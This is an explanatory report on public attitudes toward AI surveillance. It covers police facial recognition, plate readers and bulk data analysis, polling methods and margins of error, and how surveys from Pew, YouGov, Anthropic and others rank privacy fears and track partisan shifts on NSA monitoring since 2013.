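# Public attitudes toward AI surveillance and the loss of privacy

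## What AI surveillance is and how opinion about it is measured

AI surveillance is the use of artificial intelligence to identify people, follow them, or draw conclusions about them from images, communications or records. British police use it to pick wanted people out of a crowd, American border agents use it to decide which cars to stop, and intelligence agencies use it to search more data than their staff could read. Public attitudes toward it vary with the technology, the agency, the purpose, and how pollsters word the question.

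### What AI adds

The most visible capability AI adds to surveillance is identification at a distance. With footage from an ordinary street camera, an officer who wants a name has to find someone who recognises the face. Face-matching software can suggest a name while the person is still walking past.

AI also links separate records. Two American civil-liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), gave an example in the court brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). A government may buy a dataset of the movements of thousands of phones, without names. AI can match names to the phones faster than any human analyst, while merging in other records. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer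 Anthropic, described this as assembling "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". The groups and Amodei were arguing against the US Department of War at the time and had reason to stress the danger.

Linked records then allow inferences, some of them wrong, about things nobody recorded, such as where a person worships, who their friends are, or whether today's journey departs from their usual pattern.

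The last change, and perhaps the most important, is cost. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had large language models (the technology behind chatbots) search the web for the real people behind pseudonymous online profiles. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The models relied on the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, so the main change was the price. The test profiles were easier to identify than typical ones, and the experiment concerned online accounts, not government files, but the effect of lower costs also applies to government surveillance. An agency that needs a team of officers to follow one person has to choose its targets, and most people can assume that it won't choose them. That assumption is much weaker once the work costs a few dollars.

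### The systems

According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, face-matching software finds a face in an image, turns its features into a numerical template, and compares that template with others in a database to produce a similarity score. The police set a threshold, which is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 in some live systems, and disregard matches that score lower. Lowering the threshold finds more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones.

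*Police use of facial recognition* (2025), from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, describes three ways British police use the software. One is live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of images. If the system finds a possible match, it alerts a nearby officer, who decides what to do. The system deletes the biometric data of people who do not match, and the police destroy the watchlist after each operation.

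Retrospective facial recognition is used after an event. An investigator takes a face from stored footage, such as CCTV or doorbell video, and compares it with a database of police arrest photos. A trained operator checks the possible matches before passing them on.

In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer uses a phone to photograph a person and check their face against a database, without having to arrest them first.

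These uses affect very different numbers of people. In 2024, according to POST, live systems scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales, while the police ran 252,798 retrospective searches. Pollsters who ask only about "facial recognition" are asking about all of these uses at once.

A licence plate reader is a camera that automatically records passing number plates with the time and place. One reading reveals little, but an agency can search readings from a network of cameras to reconstruct a vehicle's travel history. According to the ACLU and CDT, US Customs and Border Protection runs a program that analyses drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search. Plate records are prone to function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the one announced. For example, a town may buy cameras to find stolen cars and later learn that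 another agency is searching the readings for something else.

In bulk analysis of communications and records, agencies acquire very large quantities of data and analyse it with software. They buy some of it from commercial brokers, who compile it from apps, websites, credit bureaus and public records. ACLU and CDT cite a memorandum in which the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the US military, acknowledged buying location data from American smartphones; its staff needed only internal approval to search it. Agencies also intercept data abroad, and collect Americans' messages in the process. The argument for bulk collection, as The Spokesman-Review summarised it, is that it can yield valuable intelligence about foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals. People cannot observe this analysis as they can a van with cameras on the high street. They know only what journalists, officials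 and leakers have told them, so their opinions about it have a different basis.

### Five things a poll might measure

Headlines about "what the public thinks" of surveillance run together at least five things.

Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster names a harm. Acceptability is whether they say it is permissible for a given body to use surveillance in a given way for a given purpose. A person's answers on the two can easily differ, as can their general and specific judgements. Some people in England and Wales, for example, reject live facial recognition in general but accept it for particular crimes. Support for a policy is a view about a rule or a budget, and a person who finds a use acceptable may still want Parliament to legislate before the police expand it.

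Salience is how readily a concern comes to mind without prompting. Pollsters measure it with open questions, such as what worries people about AI, which respondents answer in their own words. A harm can score high on concern but rarely come up in these answers. Behaviour is what people do, such as how they vote, whether they leave their phones at home and whether they go to demonstrations. Researchers use the term "chilling effect" when people refrain from lawful speech or conduct because they think someone is watching.

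People's opinions about AI are weak evidence of what they intend to do or will do. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, warn that supporting a use of AI does not show that a person intends to use it, and that not supporting it does not show how the person will act politically. Researchers also seldom ask about behaviour. In the 189 opinion studies that Dreksler and colleagues drew on, 88% of the questions were about what people know or judge and only 7% were about what they do.

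Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and found many overlapping terms that researchers often use interchangeably. They define acceptance as willingness to use AI. That definition works for chatbots and driverless cars but fits surveillance badly, because people don't choose to use the cameras that scan them.

### Samples, sponsors and wording

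For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers the population. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, and the pollster weights their answers so that the panel resembles the population in traits such as age and education. Weighting corrects the imbalances that the pollster knows about, but it may miss a shortage of people who dislike handing over personal data, who are presumably less keen to join a survey panel.

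Opt-in panels also attract bogus answers. Dreksler and colleagues cite research by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which found that 4–7% of respondents from opt-in sources give bogus answers that lean positive. A few percentage points of such answers can turn a plurality that calls a camera acceptable into a majority. Opt-in panels are cheap, however, and they dominate the research. Of the 112 AI opinion studies whose sampling Dreksler and colleagues could classify, only 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

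A poll's sponsor may also influence its findings. The best evidence comes from medicine, where industry-funded studies tend to reach conclusions that favour the industry. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that poll readers watch for the same practices, such as selecting convenient results or leaving others unpublished. Sponsors of polls on AI surveillance are often involved in the field themselves. The Home Office, for example, promotes police facial recognition and surveys the public about it. This doesn't make a poll wrong, but it is a good reason to check the questionnaire before relying on the press release.

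A question's wording can affect answers more than the survey's sponsor does. A survey could accurately describe live facial recognition by asking either "Should the police be able to use cameras to find wanted rapists?" or "Should the police be able to scan the face of everyone who walks down the high street?" Question order also matters, since a question about crime rates affects how safe people feel when they reach the next one. People will also answer questions about things they have never heard of. In a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about a politician whom Ipsos had made up. An "I don't know" option reduces the problem, but only 11% of the questions in the database behind *What Does the Public Think About AI?* offered one.

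### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range around a poll's result in which the true figure probably lies. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the usual reading: with a margin of 3 points at the 95% confidence level, 95 of 100 identical surveys would land within 3 points of the truth. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the formula is

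margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With *p* at 0.5 and 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points. A subgroup of 160 people has a margin of about 8 points, so results broken down by ethnicity or party are less precise than the overall results.

The margin-of-error formula accounts only for chance variation in who is sampled. It leaves out errors from bad wording, dishonest answers and people the survey never reached. It also assumes random selection, so it is a rough guide at best for an opt-in panel. Courtney Kennedy, who directs survey research at Pew, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny*.

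The margin of error for the difference between two poll results is the square root of the sum of their squared margins of error. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing American Community Survey (ACS) Estimates Using Margins of Error* treats two estimates as statistically different when the gap between them is larger than this margin.

Suppose that 54% of a city's residents call license plate readers acceptable in one poll, with a margin of error of 3 points, and 48% do so a year later, with a margin of 4. The margin of error for the difference is √(3² + 4²) = √25 = 5 points. The 6-point fall is larger than that, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Many readers would miss this because the two polls' ranges (51 to 57 and 44 to 52) overlap. If the second poll had found 50%, the fall would have been only 4 points, which chance could explain.

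The rule holds for independent samples. The percentages for two answers within one poll are not independent, because a respondent who moves to "support" has usually left "oppose". *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls* (Franklin, 2002) shows that the margin of error for the gap between them can approach twice the ordinary one. With 1,000 respondents, a lead of 45% to 40% has a margin of nearly 6 points, so the lead may be due to sampling error. No formula can make two polls comparable if they asked different questions.

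### Four explanations of concern

Why do some people worry about AI surveillance while others shrug? Four explanations recur, and they lead to different predictions.

**The privacy calculus** holds that people trade privacy against something else they want, here mostly safety. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who rejects the everyday version of this view, notes in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) how often people say that privacy "must be balanced against" security, efficiency or convenience. If the calculus is right, people should find surveillance more acceptable the more serious the crime is and the more they fear it, and less acceptable the more personal harm they expect, for instance from being misidentified.

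Nissenbaum's alternative is **contextual integrity**, which she first set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), with public surveillance as the test case. She defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, and a flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. Five things describe any flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the conditions under which it passes (the "transmission principle"). Patients can tell doctors things they would not tell an employer without trading away any privacy.

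The framework also explains why "you were in public anyway" fails to reassure people. A passer-by on a street can see who is looking at them, but not who is watching through a video camera, so a condition of the information flow has changed even though the view is the same. The framework predicts that acceptability will shift when the recipient or the conditions change, even if an agency collects nothing new. Nissenbaum concedes that inference is the hard case. Raw coordinates from a phone have no obvious meaning, so the norms of a setting may not apply to them until someone works out what they reveal.

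**Trust** is the expectation that an institution will act competently and with good intentions. Biały and colleagues report that trust in institutions can stand in for confidence in the AI systems themselves, which makes sense if most people cannot judge the software and so judge its owner. If so, people's opinion of the same camera should depend on who runs it, and the operator's reputation should matter more than technical safeguards. People may also trust a government and an AI developer to different degrees, and good surveys measure the two separately, as the one in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did. Trust also differs from legitimacy, the belief that an institution has the right to exercise its power. A person can think the police are honest and capable and still deny that they have any right to scan a crowd.

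The last explanation, **salience and knowledge**, is that people react to what they have heard about or lived through. It draws on a view, which Dreksler and colleagues trace to the political scientist John Zaller (1992), that people answer a survey question by averaging whatever considerations are on their minds at the time. Opinion should therefore move after a leak or a scandal and may drift back as the news fades. The direction depends on the news, since a story about a rapist caught by a camera and one about a wrongful arrest move opinion in opposite directions. People who know little should be the most easily swayed by a question's wording. Testing this requires a better measure of knowledge than asking people how much they know. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked respondents three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes, and counted them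 as knowledgeable only if they got all three right.

A hypothetical case shows how the four explanations differ. A town's police bought license plate readers to find stolen cars and now let federal immigration agents search the records. The privacy calculus predicts that residents who expect to be safer will approve, and that those who fear for themselves or their families will object. Contextual integrity predicts objections even from residents who like the immigration agency, because the data has gone to a recipient nobody had in mind when the plate readers went up. If opinion depends mainly on trust, residents divide according to how they see the agency, and some switch sides after an election. If it depends mainly on salience, most residents have no settled view until the local paper runs the story.

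Real surveys seldom separate these explanations this cleanly. A finding that distrustful people are more worried fits the trust explanation and the calculus equally well, since people who distrust an agency also expect it to harm them more. The most useful evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show randomly chosen groups versions of a question that differ in one detail, such as the agency or the crime.

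## Where surveillance ranks among people's fears about AI

Surveillance and privacy rank near the top of people's fears about AI in some surveys and near the bottom in others. In February 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure*. Eight months earlier, when Pew Research Center (2025) asked people who rated AI's risks as high to give their main reason in their own words, only 3% mentioned privacy or security.

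Pew drew both samples from the same panel of randomly recruited adults, so a poor sample can't explain the gap. Most of the gap reflects the difference between expressing concern about surveillance when asked about it and thinking of it unprompted.

### Fears in people's own words

In Pew's June 2025 survey, 57% of 5,023 adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. Pew asked half of the sample to give the reasons for their rating in their own words, and this half included 1,515 people with that view. *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that their most common reason was that AI erodes human abilities and connections (27%), followed by inaccurate information (18%), people's ability to control AI (17%), criminal or other bad uses (11%) and job loss (9%). A few of the answers about control or bad uses may have been prompted by concern about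 surveillance, but hardly anyone named it.

One reason more people don't name surveillance as a fear may be what they picture when they hear "AI". When Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked Americans which technology came to mind first, in *Americans and AI 2026*, about three in ten said chatbots and about one in ten said robots or science fiction. Someone who pictures a chatbot is more likely to think of wrong answers or lazy students than of surveillance cameras.

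The largest collection of unprompted fears comes from Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which covers 80,508 people in 159 countries. Anthropic is a party to a public dispute with the US Department of War over surveillance and the military use of its model, Claude. Over one week in December 2025, before Amodei's statement on that dispute, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about AI. A version of Claude asked a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers.

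The interviewer first asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and later asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". This order probably affected the answers, because someone who has just described an assistant that clears their paperwork will think of what could go wrong with that assistant rather than of largely unrelated concerns such as police cameras.

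Anthropic then used Claude to sort the transcripts. Claude gave each person one label for their main hope but as many labels for concerns as applied. People had 2.3 concerns on average, and about 11% had none. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%), human autonomy (21.9%), the loss of thinking skills (16.3%), weak governance (14.7%) and misinformation (13.6%). Surveillance and privacy came seventh, at 13.1%, almost level with malicious use (13.0%) and well ahead of existential risk (6.7%).

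Surveillance's seventh-place ranking is approximate. If Claude had sorted about 400 more transcripts into the category, surveillance would have matched misinformation, in sixth place, and with about 80 fewer it would have matched malicious use, in eighth. The category is also broad, covering mass surveillance and authoritarian control as well as companies' use of personal data. One of Anthropic's examples is a Dutch office worker who worried about AI "built for ads, spying, and bland output". The share of people who had governments in mind is presumably well below the category's 13.1%.

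On the other hand, the interviews missed many of the people who worry most about privacy. About half of American adults never use a chatbot, and Gottfried and colleagues found that most of these non-users gave privacy concerns as a reason. At most one in ten Americans use Claude. To take part, Claude users had to agree to tell a company's chatbot about their hopes and fears. Anthropic could use their answers for research, publication and improving its models, so anyone guarded about personal data had good reason to decline.

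### Western Europe and East Asia

In Western Europe, 17% of the people interviewed raised surveillance and privacy, compared with 7% in East Asia, the lowest share of any region. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, given roughly 15,000 interviews in Western Europe and 10,000 in East Asia.

A more positive view of AI in general can't explain the regional difference either. Claude rated 34.5% of the East Asian interviews as negative about AI overall, compared with 35.6% of the Western European ones, and almost equal shares in the two regions worried about jobs. East Asians were more likely to talk about losing their thinking skills (18%) or their sense of meaning (13%). Anthropic interprets this to mean that people in the West worry about who owns and controls AI, while East Asians worry more about how using it affects them personally.

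The gap may exist because privacy comes to mind more easily in Western Europe, where data protection law has been in the news for years. Western Europeans may also have less trust in the American companies that build most of the AI they use. The method may account for part of the gap too, if some people are reluctant to criticise their government to a chatbot, or if Claude recognises talk of "privacy" more readily in some languages than in others. Translation probably doesn't explain all of it, because East Asians also had the lowest rate of concern about governance (12%), a separate label that covers a related worry about institutions.

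The 7% does not measure Chinese opinion. Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, and the East Asians it quotes are from Japan and South Korea. Evidence on Chinese opinion comes from surveys carried out in China.

### Fears picked from a list

Anthropic has also run a more conventional survey, the Anthropic Public Record, and published the first results in June (Anthropic, 2026). The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms from AI concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale.

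Surveillance was among the five most common fears about AI, along with job loss (64%), dependence on AI for thinking (56%), misinformation (52%) and criminal use. Only the top three worried a majority of respondents, and every harm on the list worried at least a quarter, so between 25% and 50% worried about surveillance. More respondents worried about surveillance than about AI "going rogue". Anthropic set a low threshold for these figures, counting anyone who was at least "somewhat worried".

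Privacy ranked first in an independent survey of 1,601 Californian adults. Carnegie California, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think tank, ran the survey in June and July 2025, also through YouGov. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found that 72% picked privacy intrusion as one of the AI risks that concerned them most. Spam and fraud (65%), misinformation (64%) and cybersecurity (61%) followed, with job loss at 49%. Concern about privacy was highest among people aged 65 and over, 82% of whom picked it, compared with slightly under two-thirds of those under 45.

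Carnegie also asked Californians about the use of AI for government surveillance and data collection, and 54% were very concerned and another 27% somewhat concerned. When asked about police using facial recognition to identify suspected offenders, 44% were comfortable and another 22% said it depended on the purpose. In total, 81% had some concern about government surveillance and 66% were at least open to this form of it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 47% hold both views (81 + 66 − 100). These people seem to want limits on surveillance more than they want it to end.

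A survey can also name the subject and ask people for their reasons. *"There Will Be Less Privacy, of Course"* (Kelley and colleagues, 2023) asked 10,011 people in ten countries how they expected AI to affect privacy, and why. This approach can reveal what people mean by a loss of privacy, which a tick beside "privacy intrusion" doesn't explain. It can't show how privacy ranks against job loss, because the question has already made everyone think about privacy.

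### Why the rankings differ

The table puts the surveys in order of how much help they gave respondents.

| Survey | Who answered | Form of the question | Privacy or surveillance | Job loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 1,515 US adults who rate AI's risks as high | Main reason, in own words | 3% | 9% |
| Anthropic interviews, December 2025 | 80,508 Claude users worldwide | Open question, several concerns counted | 13.1% | 22.3% (with the economy) |
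| Anthropic Public Record, late 2025 | 51,993 Americans | 20 listed harms, each rated | 25–50% | 64% |
| Klaus and colleagues, mid-2025 | 1,601 Californians | Listed risks, several choices | 72% | 49% |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | US adults | A direct question on each subject | 71% | 71% |

Prompting makes the largest difference, for job loss as well as privacy, as the last row shows best. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The same share expected their personal information to become less secure. The two concerns look equally widespread when people are asked about each directly, but when people had to come up with a reason themselves, three times as many named jobs as privacy.

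The comparison is imperfect because Pew asked the open question a year or so before the direct ones, and only of people who already saw high risks. Expecting something to happen is also different from fearing it. But the gap between 71% and 3% is far too wide for these differences to explain. Some people may also be resigned to losing their privacy, and so expect it without seeing it as a future risk.

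The two surveys also differ in how many concerns they recorded per person. Pew asked for the main reason, and although its coders could put one reply under several headings, they averaged only a little over one per person. Claude found 2.3 concerns per person in the interviews. Surveillance and privacy therefore made up about 6% of all concerns in the interviews (13.1 ÷ 2.3 = 5.7), compared with just under 3% in Pew's survey. More than half of the apparent gap between the two surveys comes from letting people name more than one fear. The broader category and the follow-up questions may account for some of the rest.

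Surveying AI users instead of the general public probably biases the result in the opposite direction. In the Public Record, about 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home, and they were less worried than the public about each of the 20 harms. Anthropic suspects that this reflects the outlook of early adopters of technology, which seems right, since nearly two-thirds of these daily users described themselves that way, compared with 30% of the public. If Claude users elsewhere are similar, people in a random sample of the world's population might have mentioned surveillance more often than the 80,508 respondents did. But they might also have mentioned it less often, since people who have never used AI may have given its dangers little thought.

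The two lists also differ from each other, even though YouGov supplied the respondents for both. Job loss ranked first in the Public Record and ninth in California. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference between California and the country, but the labels are at least as likely a cause. "Privacy intrusion" covers advertising, data leaks and intrusive apps as well as the police, so it includes something familiar to more people than "surveillance" does. A rank also depends on what else is on the list. Pollsters who want to compare countries or years would do better to repeat one question than to compare ranks from different lists.

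### Worry about privacy and trust in those who could protect it

Of eight areas in the Public Record, privacy drew the most support for more than a minimal government role (56%), ahead of child safety (52%) and legal liability for harm (49%). People can therefore rank privacy below job loss as a fear and still most want the government to act on it.

Only 20% of the same people trusted the federal government to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 19% trusted state and local government. Far more trusted independent experts, at 43%. AI companies came last, at 15%. Anthropic had no obvious reason to want such a low figure for AI companies, which makes it easier to believe.

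People who don't trust the government to steer a technology may still want it to act, because they see nobody else with the power to fine a company. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three answers. "Privacy" is ambiguous here, though. Presumably some of the 56% wanted protection from companies, and others wanted rules for the government's own use of their data.

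Other surveys suggest that the second group is large. AI companies were the least trusted institution in the Public Record, but in California more people were uncomfortable with the government using their personal information (76%) than with private technology companies doing so (63%). The questions were about different powers. A person may prefer that elected officials rather than executives decide how AI develops, and still prefer that a company hold their data, because a company can't arrest them. Even so, 59% of Californians did not trust companies to build and use AI in ways that protect personal data.

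Trust in government also depends on who is in office. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Over that period, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and the share without confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans but rose by 20 points, to 74%, among Democrats.

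## American opinion of federal monitoring, 2013 to 2026

Republicans and Democrats had switched positions on federal surveillance well before they did so on the government's ability to regulate AI. The best-documented case concerns Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. In June 2013 he gave journalists classified NSA documents, and their first stories described two programs. In one, the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans under secret court orders. The records showed which number called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. In the other, called PRISM, the agency was obtaining emails and other online data from large internet companies.

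AI played little part in the argument that followed, but it now makes data like phone records and emails easy to search. The polls from that summer show how Americans reacted when they learned that an agency held such records in bulk.

### The first reaction to Snowden

Most Americans at first accepted the NSA's tracking of phone records. Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013) reports a survey of 1,004 adults on June 6–9, while news of the tracking was still breaking. In the survey, 56% called the tracking an acceptable way to investigate terrorism, and 41% called it unacceptable. Asked which was more important, 62% chose investigating threats and 34% chose protecting privacy.

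Internet monitoring was less popular. 45% thought the government should be able to monitor everyone's email and online activity if officials said this might prevent attacks, and 52% disagreed. Support had also been 45% in July 2002, less than a year after the September 11 attacks, so the leak had not reduced it.

Twenty-seven percent of people were following the news about phone records very closely, and 35% were not following it at all. Among those who found the tracking unacceptable, 31% were following very closely, compared with 21% of those who accepted it. This pattern is consistent with the salience explanation, which holds that news coverage creates concern, but it would also appear if people who already disliked surveillance were more interested in reading about it.

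A week later, on June 12–16, Pew Research Center (2013) asked about the government's collection of phone and internet data as part of anti-terrorism efforts, and 48% approved while 47% disapproved. Unlike the earlier question, this one included internet data, so the lower approval doesn't prove that anyone had changed their mind. When Pew Research Center (2013) polled again on July 17–21, 50% approved and 44% disapproved.

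In the July poll, for the first time since the question was introduced in 2004, more people worried that anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties than worried that they had not gone far enough to protect the country (35%). Six weeks of leaks had little effect on approval of the program itself, but they coincided with this shift in concern. Confidence in the privacy of personal data remained low after news coverage declined. Madden and Rainie (2015), in *Americans’ Attitudes About Privacy, Security and Surveillance*, found that many people wanted control over their personal information but doubted that government agencies or businesses could keep it private and secure.

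### How the parties changed places

Opinion changed much more within each party than it did nationally. In January 2006, a few weeks after the press revealed an earlier NSA program under President George W. Bush, 75% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats called that program acceptable. In June 2013, with Barack Obama in office, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats accepted the phone tracking. National acceptance rose only from 51% to 56%.

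The 2006 and 2013 questions described different programs, so the change in answers does not necessarily show that people accept surveillance when they trust the president who controls it. In 2006, pollsters asked about listening to calls and reading emails between suspected terrorists in the United States and people abroad, without court approval. In 2013, they asked about tracking the calls of millions of people, under court orders. A Democrat who cares most about court approval and a Republican who cares most about not monitoring innocent people could both have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the president. In Nissenbaum's terms, the programs differed in whom the information was about and the conditions under which it was passed on.

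Later polls make the partisan explanation more convincing, because the gap between the parties kept reversing. Pew Research Center (2023) found that 71% of Americans were concerned about how the government uses the data it collects about them, up from 64% in 2019. Between the two surveys, the presidency had passed from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. Republicans accounted for the rise, while Democrats' views barely changed. According to party figures that America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, took from the survey, 77% of Republicans were concerned in 2023, up 14 points from 2019.

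| Date | President | What the pollster asked | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2006 | Bush (R) | NSA monitoring of suspects without court approval is acceptable | 75% | 36% |
| June 2013 | Obama (D) | NSA tracking of phone records is acceptable | 52% | 64% |
| May 2023 | Biden (D) | Concerned about how the government uses data | 77% | 65% |
| June 2026 | Trump (R) | Collecting phone and internet data is justified | 31% | 11% |

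In each row, supporters of the president's party were more accepting or less worried. The questions differ too much for any other comparison, so the table does not show, for example, that Republicans became less tolerant of surveillance between 2006 and 2026.

Trust in the agencies has followed the same pattern. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), 49% of Republicans had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies, up from 26% in 2024. Among Democrats, the share fell from 72% to 41%. The survey was mainly about factual information, so respondents may have been thinking of official statistics rather than wiretaps. Even so, a 31-point drop in two years seems unlikely to reflect a considered reassessment of how well the agencies work.

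Partisanship doesn't explain every change in opinion since Snowden, though. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law behind PRISM, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who are in touch with those foreigners. In an August 2021 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 46% of respondents opposed the warrantless reading of emails between people outside the United States, and 27% supported it. Ten years earlier, 47% had supported it and 30% had opposed it.

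A Democrat was president both times, so a change of party can't explain that 20-point fall in support. Fading fear of terrorism probably explains some of it, as the privacy calculus would predict. The question also concerned foreigners' emails, which should be the easiest for Americans to let the government read. More recently, Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* reported a Data for Progress poll that found majorities against warrantless surveillance, though Demand Progress is a campaign group that also opposes it.

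### Two surveys a year apart

The most detailed recent evidence comes from two YouGov surveys that share most of their questions. *Privacy and Govt. Surveillance* (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult citizens between May 30 and June 3, 2025, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) surveyed 1,003 adult citizens on June 15–18, 2026, with a margin of 4 points. A change between the two surveys has to exceed √(3.7² + 4²), or about 5.4 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This threshold is approximate because both samples came from an opt-in panel.

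The share of Americans willing to sacrifice more personal privacy for less crime and terrorism fell from 42% to 34%. The share who thought surveillance had increased since Trump became president rose from 48% to 60%. Both changes are clearly larger than the margin of error.

The share who thought the government goes too far in collecting Americans' phone and internet data rose from 43% in 2025 to 48% in 2026. The rise is within the margin of error, and the question's wording also changed. The 2025 question mentioned that the government might strike "about the right balance". The 2026 question mentioned only going too far or not far enough, with "strikes the right balance" listed among the answers, so respondents had slightly less encouragement to choose the middle option.

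Even the clear changes need careful interpretation. The share of Americans willing to give up privacy fell from 42% in 2025 to 34% in 2026, but YouGov (2025) gives a figure of 35% for March 2017. Willingness in 2026 was therefore about the same as nine years earlier, and the 2025 result may be the unusual one. Timing could also have affected how many people said surveillance had increased. Trump had been back in office for a little over four months at the time of the 2025 survey and seventeen months at the time of the 2026 survey, so someone who thought surveillance was growing slowly and steadily could have answered "stayed the same" in 2025 and "increased" in 2026.

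Strong disapproval of Trump's handling of surveillance rose from 32% to 42%, which is harder to attribute to the passage of time. But concern that the government could use surveillance to target political opponents or suppress dissent barely changed, from 71% in 2025 to 72% in 2026, even though people increasingly thought surveillance was expanding.

### Whether the changes followed party lines

Trump was president during both surveys. If people judge surveillance mainly by who is in charge, the two parties' views should have moved apart from one survey to the next, and the results can show whether they did. Without a survey under a Democratic president, the results can't show whether the parties switch positions.

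| Share who agree, 2025 → 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would give up privacy for less crime and terrorism | 39% → 30% | 36% → 25% | 54% → 48% |
| Government goes too far in collecting data | 47% → 59% | 49% → 52% | 32% → 32% |
| Collecting phone and internet data is an unnecessary intrusion | 61% → 73% | 61% → 56% | 44% → 49% |
| Surveillance has increased under Trump | 65% → 76% | 43% → 60% | 38% → 46% |
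| Acceptable to monitor US citizens' online activity | 23% → 12% | 22% → 21% | 42% → 40% |
| Acceptable to monitor political activists' online activity | 29% → 19% | 37% → 35% | 72% → 70% |

Each group had about 280 to 460 members, so a change of less than roughly 9 or 10 points within a group could be sampling error.

Changes in opinion on data collection and on whom the government may monitor largely fit the partisan account. The share of Democrats who think the government goes too far in collecting data rose by 12 points, and the share who accept monitoring of US citizens fell by half. Republicans' views hardly changed on either question. Democrats accounted for most of the small national rise in "goes too far" responses.

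The account does not explain why people became less willing to trade privacy for safety. That willingness fell in all three groups, and it fell most among independents, by 11 points. The belief that surveillance had grown also spread fastest among independents. Many of them lean toward a party, so they are not neutral, but they have less reason than Democrats to object to something simply because Trump is doing it.

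Party also affects how much surveillance people will tolerate, but it does not fully determine their view. Even with a Republican president in office, 49% of Republicans called the collection of phone and internet data an unnecessary intrusion, and 31% thought it justified.

YouGov separated opinion of the agency from opinion of the president more clearly by asking how often technology companies should share their customers' data when various federal agencies request it. For the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), 16% of Americans said never, compared with 31% for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants. The difference was larger among Democrats, at 16% for the FBI and 45% for ICE, while 9% of Republicans said never for each agency.

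The data, the companies and the president were the same in both cases, and only the recipient differed. Contextual integrity predicts that the recipient will matter, but not obviously that it will matter to only one party. Trust in the particular agency better explains the partisan difference. The privacy calculus may also contribute, since 41% of Hispanic respondents ruled out sharing with ICE, compared with 27% of white respondents, and Hispanic Americans may have more reason to fear for relatives or friends.

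People also trust some parts of the government more than others. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 citizens in February and March, found that 54% trusted law enforcement agencies at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, compared with 47% for technology companies, 42% for intelligence agencies and 37% for "the U.S. government". A poll that asks only about "the government" may therefore understate people's trust in the agency that operates a particular system.

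### Suspects, citizens and kinds of data

Answers in these surveys depend most on who is being monitored. In June 2026, 75% of respondents thought it acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of suspected terrorists, and 69% thought so for suspected domestic extremists, compared with 24% for US citizens and 17% for pregnant women.

These answers are not entirely consistent. Monitoring politicians was acceptable to 54%, monitoring government workers to 46% and monitoring gun owners to 40%, although almost everyone in these groups is a US citizen. Respondents presumably think of themselves and their neighbours when asked about "U.S. citizens", while a narrower label suggests a reason for watching someone. A small change in the label can also matter, as 41% accepted monitoring political activists but 34% accepted monitoring people who attend protests.

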